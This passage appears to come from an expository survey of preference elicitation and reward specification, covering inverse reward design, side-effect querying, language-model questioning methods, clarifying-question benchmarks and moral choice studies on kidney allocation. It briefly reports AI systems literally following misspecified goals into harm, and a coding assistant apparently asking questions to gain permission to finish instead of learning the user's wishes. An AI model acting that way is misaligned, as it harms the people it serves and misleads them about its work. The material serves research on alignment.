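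Another remedy is to update the goal regularly. At each update, the person lists the attributes for which a little more of the shared resources would help her most. The machine improves those for a short time, and then she makes a new list. This reliably helps only if the machine works slowly enough for her to react and never lowers an attribute without using the freed resources for its goal. Without the second condition, the machine could do unlimited damage before the next update, so the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.

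Neither remedy alone guarantees the best result, but in the model the two together do. Each round's goal contains the attribute that would gain most from more resources and the one that would lose least from having fewer, while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the holiday budget starts with 400 dollars for flights, 800 for hotels and 1,800 for food. The first round covers flights and food and moves each to 1,100. The second covers hotels and one of the others, say flights, and moves each to 950. Further rounds bring all three closer to 1,000.

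To choose the right pair, however, the person has to know how much she currently cares about every attribute, including the ones she left out at the start. If she knew that, she could often have given the machine a better goal. The method is more realistic when she can notice a problem after it appears, such as a food budget that has become too small.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. It requires every attribute to compete for the same resources, but some attributes improve together. Nonstop flights are usually quicker, so a site that optimizes only for duration will often reduce connections as well. The theorem also assumes that the machine can keep changing the world in whatever way raises its score. A booking site can only choose from the flights on sale, so the traveller's loss can't exceed the gap between the best and worst of them. The theorem therefore applies better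 to a machine with broad control over a budget or a business than to one that picks from a list.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A more cautious machine can consider which situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. Her goal contains no sensible value for lava, so when the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the goal literally.

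Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, much as the Bayesian programs described earlier treat an answer to a question. It works as follows:

1. Assume that Alice was more likely to pick a reward function if it led to good behaviour, by her true goal, on the maps where she tested it.
2. Use this assumption to calculate how probable each possible true goal is.
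3. Draw a sample of possible goals according to these probabilities.
4. Choose the route whose worst result, across all the goals in the sample, is least bad.

The test maps contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way on them whatever weight Alice gave lava. It therefore learns a lot about how Alice compares dirt with grass but nothing about how she feels about lava.

Suppose the short route has four steps, one of them through lava, and the long route has eight steps without lava. Each step lowers the score by 1. The three sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10.

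| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Long, around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximized the average would take the short route, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out, but one that plans for the worst case goes around.

Rewards are relative, so the worst case depends on which reference point the designer counts as zero. If the robot compares every route with staying put, it will tend not to move when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing routes with typical behaviour on the test maps, probably because the new maps were similar to them. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

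In the simulations, lava covered 5% of each new map. Robots using inverse reward design entered it much less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. In some versions, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings. It still usually avoided lava when Alice's reward used those readings directly. It did worse when a program first classified everything as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward used those labels. The robot then had to find weights on the sensor readings that matched behaviour based on the labels, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

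The method also helped when a goal relied on a misleading clue. On the test maps, two sensors always agreed about where the target was, but on the new maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a place that both sensors identified as the target.

The experiments used simple maps, and the researchers picked the stated rewards at random or set them by hand instead of collecting them from real designers. The robot relies on a simple model of designers' mistakes, whereas a real designer might make the same mistake every time. The method also fails if the true goal is not among the possibilities the robot considers.

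Caution makes the robot less useful even when everything works as intended. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold worth 10 instead of lava, the robot in the table would still go around it and end up with −8 instead of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be an important part of the solution.

### Asking about side effects

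*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing such questions. Its robot sorts the features of a building into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says it is free.

In their main example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would make it dirty. The other routes go through a closed door. On the way to the door, the robot can move one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile, or spend longer walking around them. The building also contains a third box and another door.

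Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones matter. It plans the best route as if it were allowed to change anything. This route affects the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of features that matter. The robot then plans again without changing the carpet, which adds the closed door and the first box. Ruling out changes to the first box as well adds the second box. The robot continues until no plan adds anything new. The third box and the other door are never added, so asking about them would be pointless.

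If the robot can ask only one question, it uses minimax regret to choose the subject. Suppose it already has permission to open the door, and the possible routes take these times:

- crossing the carpet: 6 minutes
- moving the first box: 8 minutes
- moving the second box: 9 minutes
- walking around the boxes: 12 minutes

If the machine asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the first box was movable. It then takes 12 minutes instead of 8, a regret of 4 minutes. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that the box is off limits but the carpet was free, a regret of 6. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

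Without an answer, the robot may have to take an unnecessarily long route, or it may have no permitted route at all. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues look for a way to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

Both methods work only if the machine's model includes the relevant features. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model omits this side effect. The robot would not ask about the rug. A booking site has the same problem if its data omits which connections require a transit visa.

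Leaving things alone is not always right either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the worker carrying boxes past a vase. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred to those people, they may believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely. A simple list of free and locked features can't represent this, because whether the worker may break the vase depends on what is in the boxes and who needs it. Zhang and colleagues mention permissions that depend on other features, such as leaving inner doors open only while the outer doors are closed, but their main method does not include them.

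## Stating goals in ordinary language to a language model

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, accepts goals stated in English sentences. A user can tell it to "leave the vase alone unless someone needs the medicine at once", which a list of free and locked features cannot express. A traveller can mention a connecting airport she dislikes, a bad knee or a nervous companion, even if no designer thought of these attributes. But she rarely says how much each wish matters, so the model has to estimate the trade-offs.

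### What a request leaves open

One test request in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes from a student who wants two tickets from Chicago to New York for a weekend. The flight must leave on Saturday or after 12:30 on Friday afternoon, and each ticket can cost at most 400 dollars. The student "strongly" prefers to leave after 3:30 on Friday, "highly" prefers a nonstop flight and has a "slight" preference against Newark airport. Among flights that meet all the criteria, the student wants the cheapest.

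Suppose these three Friday flights are on sale:

| Flight | Departure | Stops | Airport | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | 4 pm | none | Newark | \$390 |
| Early | 2 pm | none | LaGuardia | \$210 |
| Connecting | 4 pm | one | LaGuardia | \$150 |

All three flights are within the limits. Suppose leaving at four instead of two is worth $100 to the student, a nonstop flight is worth $80, and avoiding Newark is worth $20. Then the connecting flight is best. If a nonstop flight is worth $200 instead, the early flight is best. If leaving later is worth $250 and a nonstop flight is worth $300, the Newark flight is best. The words "strongly", "highly" and "slight" fit all three cases. A model that took the request literally would use price only to break ties, so it would book the Newark flight, even though the student might not be willing to pay $180 more to leave two hours later.

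People can state a trade-off when they think of it. In another of these requests, a student shopping for headphones prefers a rating of 4.8 from 20,000 reviews to one of 4.9 from 1,000. This answers a pairwise query before the program has to ask it. The student also prefers heavier headphones because light ones can feel cheap, a preference that a program guessing from other shoppers' tastes could easily get wrong.

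A request can be vague even when it includes a number. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Conjecture and Inquiry*, discuss the software requirement "The system should support at least 1000 concurrent users." This doesn't specify how bad 950 would be. If satisfaction falls in a straight line from 1 at 1,000 users to 0 at 900, then 950 users score 0.5. If it reaches 0 only at 500 users, they score 0.9. Wang and Chen's program drafts a satisfaction function with a default tolerance of 10%. It then adjusts the draft the way the client changed the most similar earlier draft, and asks questions to correct the remaining errors. They report that with as few as five rounds of questions, the result was up to 40 times closer to the correct function than the results of rival methods.

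### Letting the model ask

Someone who says she enjoys tennis articles might follow professional tennis or want to improve her serve. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model ask about such gaps. Their method, generative active task elicitation or GATE, works as follows:

1. The program gives the model a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tells it to write an informative question that is easy to answer.
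2. The person answers in her own words, in as much detail as she likes.
3. The program adds the question and answer to the conversation and returns to step 1 until the time is up.
4. The model reads the whole conversation and predicts what she would decide in new cases.

The conversation serves as the statement of the goal, so nobody writes down a utility function. The researchers tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and ask whether the person would read it. It could ask a yes/no question about a general interest, such as health. Or it could ask an open question about the person's hobbies and why they enjoy them, which can reveal the most but is harder to answer.

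In Li and colleagues' experiment, 388 people each spent five minutes on one of three tasks: choosing articles to read, deciding which email addresses a program should accept, or judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some people answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled sample articles. The model's questions often produced more useful information than either alternative. People also said that answering took less effort and raised points they hadn't considered. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that asking questions helps than about which kind of question is best.

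### Combining a language model with Bayesian questions

A language model can write a good question without calculating how much the answer would help. In a simulated conversation in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), GPT-3.5 followed up on something the user liked and then asked the same question again.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, therefore divide the work. The language model handles the words, and a Bayesian program like those described earlier chooses the questions:

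1. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The Bayesian program starts with a range of possible weights for each feature, wider for the ones ranked as more important.
3. It considers every pair of options with two features each, and picks the pair whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights.
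4. The language model turns that pair into a question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses one, and the Bayesian program updates the weights and returns to step 3.

Ten features give 45 options and 990 pairs, few enough to check them all. About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The calculated questions led to better predictions than pairwise questions that the language model chose itself. The Bayesian program also predicted people's choices better than the language model did from the same answers. So the language model had trouble both choosing the questions and using the answers.

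However, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones in some comparisons, possibly because an open answer can include a feature missing from the list of ten.

The model can also suggest missing features. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) showed people a simulated agent picking apples near its neighbours' orchards and asked whether it behaved respectfully. From their explanations, GPT-4 Turbo guessed the criterion they were using, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggested others, such as helping to pick up garbage. People could accept or reject each suggestion, and the system then asked about the cases where its predictions were least certain. In two studies with 30 people in total, it captured their individual definitions of respectful behaviour significantly more accurately than simpler systems.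 But people often construct preferences while answering, so a suggestion can add a criterion they would not otherwise have adopted.

### Choosing from a description alone

Jovine and colleagues tested two ways for a language model to search a long list of options without asking the person anything after the initial request.

In the first method, the model reads the request and proposes a weight for each numerical attribute. The program scores every option and shows the model a full description of the highest-scoring one. The model then revises the weights, for example because the price seems too high for that brand, and the program rescores the options. The second method is a tournament. The model picks the best of 32 randomly drawn options, does this 24 times, and then picks the best of the 24 winners.

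The researchers tried both methods on two sets of flights, a list of headphones, and 4,938 possible exam timetables for a university. For each task, one person with relevant experience wrote the request and ranked the best options. Both methods generally matched or beat simple alternatives, such as weighting all attributes equally or having the model rank the whole list at once.

The first method did well when a weighted sum suited the request. The researchers measured this fit by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights and counting how often the top-scoring option was on the expert's list. This happened for 34% of the sets in the easier flight task but only 0.15% in the timetable task. When they removed the hard limits from the headphone request, the share rose from 6% to 24% and the method's choices improved. The tournament was more reliable across tasks, but it can miss good options by chance.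 Each timetable has only about a 14% chance of appearing in at least one of the 24 draws, so the expert's favourite will probably never reach the model.

The requests left enough open that human readers could misjudge the trade-offs too. When four other people read them and searched the same lists, many of their top choices were not among the options the expert had ranked.

The researchers also deleted the requests, leaving only the attribute definitions. In the tournament, this made Llama 3.3's choices worse on all four tasks. For the other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it usually made no clear difference, so that model may have relied largely on general assumptions about what makes a good flight or pair of headphones. Jovine and colleagues suggest this could be because the model is relatively small. Users therefore risk getting a sensible flight from a model that made little use of what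 they wrote.

### Training a model to ask in order

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, train a model to ask a series of questions. A clarifying question is one that a model asks before it answers or acts. They start from a complete written profile of someone's taste in films and work backwards:

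1. A large language model sorts the facts in the profile from general to specific, such as genre first and favourite directors later.
2. It writes a question that each fact would answer.
3. The program removes the most specific fact, then the next, until the profile is empty.
4. At each stage, a smaller model learns to produce the question that would restore the fact just removed.

After training, the small model started with broad questions about genre and decade and moved on to details such as humour and special effects. In the test, it could ask up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on one measure of overlapping wording and from 0.28 to 0.49 on another, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

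These scores measure how much of a profile the questions recovered, not whether anyone got a better film. Like the polyhedral methods, the trained questioner is designed to learn everything about a person, even facts that would not change the recommendation. The users were also simulated. One language model had written the profiles from real people's film ratings, and another answered the questions by looking up the profile. When the researchers replaced the second model with one they had trained to answer the questions, the scores rose even though the questioner was the same, so the scores partly measure how well the simulated user answers.

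### Stopping after eight questions

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, add a rule for stopping. Their program asks fixed-choice survey questions about a person's values and uses the answers to make a language model respond more as that person would. It works as follows:

1. A model trained on thousands of other people's surveys turns the answers so far into a profile of 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each one is.
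2. The program draws 64 profiles that fit the answers.
3. For each question not yet asked, it estimates how much the answer would help predict the person's answers to a set of target questions.
4. It asks the most helpful question and updates the profile.
5. It stops when the best remaining question would help much less than the first one did, by a fraction set in advance.

The main test used World Values Survey answers from 848 people in the United States and Britain who were not in the program's training data. On average, the program stopped after 8.1 of 131 available questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a complete set of answers would have brought. The first question alone achieved 43.5%, and the first two achieved 70.1%. A standard adaptive questionnaire stopped after 6.7 questions on average and achieved 31.2% of the improvement. With its best stopping threshold,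 it achieved 42.2%.

However, even all 131 answers would apparently have raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. The program was 1.65 points more accurate than the standard method at its best threshold, and that lead is about half of the full improvement. How well stopping early works also depends on the subject. On a second survey of 858 Americans, the program asked about a quarter of the 33 questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement, which was not clearly better than the standard method. On simulated food preferences, it needed 14.7 of 20 comparisons to achieve 95.6%, while the standard method stopped after 10 with 93.4% of its own best result.

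Giving a language model more information about a person does not ensure that it uses the information well. Xu and colleagues also compared their profile with putting all of a person's answers into the model's instructions. Predictions made with the profile were more accurate by 2.6 points on the World Values Survey and about equally accurate on the second survey. When the model wrote opinions based on the answers in its instructions, it repeated the person's general beliefs in 78% of the texts, even when they were off the topic.

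### Tests with simulated users

The survey answers in that test came from real people, but the program only looked up answers they had already given, so nobody could get tired, misread a question because of the one before it, or ask what a question meant. Tests in which a language model plays the user allow free conversation, but the model may make up preferences it was never given.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has one model play a person with a task and another carry out the task on a computer. When the second model asked a question, 78% of the simulated person's answers added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. A model can therefore ask a sensible question and still score badly because the simulated person answered wrongly.

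Using one model for several roles adds another risk. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether coding programs clarify a client's incomplete requirements, and it uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the client, a supervisor and the judge. If the model misinterprets a requirement in one role, it may do the same in another, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

### How often assistants ask

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that assistants usually start work without asking. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated users left out requirements mostly in tasks that involved finding information. Even in those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in only 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23%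 were not about any requirement.

The agents responded more reliably to an explicit instruction. In tasks where they had to take an action, they asked the user a question in 78% of runs when told that the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when told to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group were only requests for confirmation. A traveller who wants an assistant to consult her should therefore say so in her request.

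How often language models ask questions varies a good deal by model and task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which quarter's data to use, while Claude asked broader ones about the format of the result. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work, so a wrong guess could already have wasted some of it.

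The number of questions can also be misleading. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a real coding project in which the assistant asked the human 35 structured questions, but 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. With many of those 24, the assistant may have been seeking permission to finish rather than trying to find out what the person wanted.

Making models ask more often won't help if they ask the wrong questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding assistants that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that looks for disagreements between several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. It proposes writing a program for each possible answer to a question and checking whether the programs behave differently, because if they don't, the answer can't affect the result. On a benchmark of coding tasks, this method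 gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested. It applies the same principle as the value-of-information methods, and it works well for code because a computer can run each version.

### Being asked can make people check less

The previous section's model of when asking is worthwhile counts only one drawback of a question, the effort of answering it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found another drawback. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half received an answer straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

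Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. In one part, the participant had to get a smart lock installed within a week but could install it herself or have someone else do it. The clarifying questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts, and the answer then followed what the participant had said. If the assistant had not asked about a preference, the program picked one at random.

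Each participant made three decisions. One of the assistant's answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the fault by comparing them with the answer. Participants then either used the answer unchanged or wrote what they wanted changed.

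| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | yes |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | yes |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | yes |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | no |
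| Faults participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | no |
| Answers for which they opened a source | 46% | 37% | no |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and named the fault in 23% of cases. When the fault was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37% of cases. The group that was not asked questions accepted 39%, so most of the additional acceptance was of answers with faults in the parts the assistant had asked about.

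The questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13, so they did not clearly make people worse at telling the two apart. People who had answered questions also felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant, how useful they found its answers or how mentally demanding they found it to judge them. Measuring only trust or satisfaction would therefore not have revealed that the questions led people to accept more faulty answers.

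Some of the faster acceptance was justified, because answers that followed people's stated preferences suited them better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. Zheng and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalised answer. That would require a group that received equally personalised answers without being asked. Familiarity may also explain some of the time saved, since people had already thought about two of the three parts before they read the answer.

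The decisions had no real consequences, and participants sent a ready-made request instead of writing their own. All the faults were broken requirements. The researchers left out factual errors because only one of 21 people in a pilot study found a factual error, while six found a broken requirement. The two groups may also differ in noticing and naming faults, but by too little for a study of 180 people to detect.

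If the acceptance rates hold elsewhere, the value of a question depends on how reliable the assistant is. If accepting a correct answer unchanged saves the user 1 unit of effort and accepting a faulty one adds 10 units, asking helps on balance only when fewer than about one answer in ten is faulty. This limit would be higher if the questions also made the answers suit her much better.

Zheng and colleagues suggest some remedies but have not tested them. The assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. It could take more care when checking the parts it asked about, or ask the user afterwards to compare the answer with her requirements. Firm limits are the easiest requirements to enforce. For the trip from Chicago to New York, an ordinary program could reject any ticket over 400 dollars and any Friday flight before 12:30, without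 relying on the student or the language model to notice the problem.

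## Moral goals, and people who cannot say which matters more

A student booking a flight is the best judge of how much a nonstop flight is worth to them. Someone deciding which of two patients gets a kidney is choosing for other people, and a wrong weight could shorten a patient's life by years. Researchers have nevertheless used much the same method for such decisions. They treat need, expected benefit and similar considerations as attributes, ask people to choose between patients, and fit weights to the answers.

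### Weights from choices between patients

In Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants said which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. One pair was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
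| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Body weight | underweight | obese |

Suppose one participant's answers fit a score that gives a patient 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each dependent, 0.1 for each year of waiting, and none for work or body weight. Patient A scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and patient B scores 2.0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.3. Under the choice model introduced earlier, she would pick each patient half the time.

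She can use a score like this without believing that only consequences matter. She could also subtract points for past crimes, even if she thinks they don't affect how well the transplant will work.

### The same patients on another day

Most such surveys ask each question once. Boerstler and colleagues repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the attributes so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding everyone who had given fewer than 300 answers.

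Stability here is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer when the same pair was repeated. It was about 99% for pairs where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and between 86% and 90% for the four pairs that divided people. The pair in the table divided people almost evenly, with 53% of all answers favouring patient A, and had a stability of 86%.

That is far from random, since someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59% on this measure. But a person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time when asked twice. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

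The best predictor of these changes was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights. So, as with flights, the most informative answers are the least reliable. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer to the pair in the table, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, because one pair differed on all five attributes and still had a stability of 99%.

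The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.6% |

People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of their sessions, while the models of a single person used one session each and so had far less data. The simulated person shows how much the lack of data alone lowers agreement. The remaining gap of nine points could mean that people changed their minds between sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues suggest, but random errors on close pairs would also lower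 agreement.

To tell a change of mind from wavering, a researcher can repeat a pair within a session as well as between sessions. Someone who gives one answer throughout Monday's session and the other throughout Friday's has probably changed her mind, while someone who gives both answers on Monday is more likely to be wavering. The second study repeated its six pairs twice per session, and so did a follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which described patients by eight attributes, including their drinking and the chance that their body would reject the kidney.

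How a program should use repeated answers depends on whether a person is wavering at random or has changed her mind. If she wavers at random and gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. If she has changed her mind, the majority could reflect a view she no longer holds, so the program should rely on her latest answers.

All the participants were online workers, mostly in the United States, with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might be more stable, or less.

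### Rules that no weights can reproduce

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people make these decisions. Each person discussed which attributes should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices. For the pair in the table, 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One of the 12 said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

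Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight per unit can't express. One said that losing a parent is terrible whether a patient has one child or two, so she counted only whether there were any dependents. Several counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis. An additive utility function can represent both rules if the scale for each attribute has the right shape. Two others cared about dependent children only if the children or the patient were young. This interaction between attributes requires one of the larger forms described earlier.

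Another common rule causes more trouble. One participant put years of life first, and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and there are three patients:

- **Patient C** gains 10 years and has two dependents.
- **Patient D** gains 14 years and has one dependent.
- **Patient E** gains 18 years and has none.

The participant chooses C over D because the years are close and C has more dependents. She chooses D over E for the same reason, but E over C because an eight-year difference is not close. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, so a program that fits one will treat at least one of her answers as an error, even though she applied her rule perfectly.

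Whether the program should copy the rule is a separate question. Ignoring small differences may be a way to save effort, which she would give up if someone showed her the circle. Refusing to count one bereaved child against two looks more like a moral conviction. The program can't tell from choices alone which kind of rule a person is using, so if it is meant to respect convictions and correct shortcuts, it has to ask for reasons.

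The reasons people give also have limits. Many participants said weighing the attributes came closest to what they were doing, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Four of the 20 changed their opinion about an attribute while discussing it. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision.

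A follow-up, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), builds models from rules like these. It tests them on Boerstler and colleagues' data and on simulated people who follow rules from the interviews. It reports that the models are accurate and give more insight into how people decide than standard models. The simulated part of the test favours these models because they were built to contain the kind of rule the simulated people follow.

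### When the next question depends on unreliable answers

Active learning is another name for choosing each question based on earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). They compared three programs on simulated people who answered up to 50 pairwise questions. The first program picked pairs at random, the second picked the pair whose answer it was least able to predict, and the third, which was Bayesian, picked the pair with the highest expected information. They scored each program by how many of 1,000 new choices it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

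The simulations broke three assumptions in turn:

- **Stable preferences.** Partway through, the simulated person changed her weights, for example by dropping every attribute except the most important one. With five attributes and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian program overtook random questioning within ten more. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active programs did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions to suit her old views.
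- **A correct model.** The person used if-then rules, interactions between attributes, or information that the program didn't have, while the program assumed a weighted sum. A small mismatch left active learning with some advantage. A large one removed it.
- **Limited noise.** When the person had fixed weights but made random errors in comparing the scores, the Bayesian program kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, careful selection rarely helped.

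The last result matters because either of these two kinds of noise could explain what the kidney study found. Both make people's choices less stable when patients have similar scores, so a designer can't assume that the helpful case applies.

Some of these problems have technical remedies. For example, a program could give less weight to old answers or allow for interactions from the start. But Keswani and colleagues point out that most remedies require the designer to know in advance which assumption will fail. The simulated people also had linear or rule-based preferences, which are simpler than those of real people, so the study shows how active learning can fail but not how often it does.

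### Building a utility function from fragments

Besides the difficulties of measuring a moral utility function, there is a dispute about whether one exists. One side accepts that people don't have a consistent one, but thinks a program can assemble an adequate one from what they do have.

The raw material is partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as "it is worse if a patient who dies leaves a dependent behind", and has some strength. The program could assemble them as follows:

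1. Collect the partial preferences a person has at a given time, using short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to push her towards an answer.
2. Group similar ones together and extend each group to cases she hasn't considered, giving less weight to preferences about situations far from ordinary life.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, so that conflicting preferences produce a compromise.
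4. Adjust the weights to fit her preferences about her own preferences, known as meta-preferences.
5. Check the result against broad convictions, such as that nobody should be killed, in case the earlier steps have led somewhere terrible.

The fourth step fits the kidney interviews well. Some participants worried that they valued dependents too highly because they were parents themselves. If the participant with the scores above has this worry and halves the points for a dependent, patient A's score falls from 2.3 to 1.9 and the kidney goes to patient B. The program would never have made this correction from her choices alone.

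The argument for ending up with a utility function is practical. Such a function covers new cases and is less likely than a set of conflicting wishes to drift as a machine revises itself. It needs to respect what the person cares about well enough to avoid outcomes she would clearly reject, but it doesn't have to match a utility function already hidden in her mind.

The hardest part may be hidden in the second step. Someone can value conscious experience without any idea how to tell which physical systems are conscious, and grouping her preferences with machine learning won't answer that. A different objection applies to the third step: a weighted sum ranks every pair of options, so using one assumes that every pair has a ranking.

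### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects that assumption. On her view, there are hard choices in which neither option is better and yet the two are not equal. The standard argument for this possibility is the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two patients, it runs as follows:

1. After careful thought, the participant doesn't judge that A has the stronger claim to the kidney, or that B does.
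2. Suppose that this is because their claims are exactly equal.
3. Now improve A's case slightly, so that the transplant would give A 11 years of life instead of 10. She judges that this improved A has a stronger claim than the original A.
4. If the original A and B had equal claims, the improved A must have a stronger claim than B.
5. But she doesn't judge that the improved A has a stronger claim than B. One extra year doesn't settle the matter.
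6. So the original claims were not equal. Neither was stronger, weaker or equal.

Options related in this way are called incommensurable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the idea with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He would still have been undecided if he could have contributed slightly more to the war.

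The fitted score can't represent step 5. It gives the improved A 2.4 points and B 2.3, so it ranks A higher. The participant's choices can hardly expose this mistake. The choice model predicts that she will pick the improved A 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 1,500 answers. If she finds the patients incommensurable and picks one arbitrarily, her answers could look like the ones the model predicts.

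A single choice is even less informative. In Wang's example, a traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona. He may prefer Lisbon, he may have picked it arbitrarily, or he may have started with no preference and formed one by deliberating. Chang and Wang both think people can resolve hard choices in this last way. In the kidney survey, a participant might decide, after several sessions, to be someone who puts dependents first. A program that fits one set of weights to all her answers would treat an arbitrary answer from the first week and an answer based on that commitment from the second week as evidence of the same fixed trade-off.

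### Perhaps she just doesn't know

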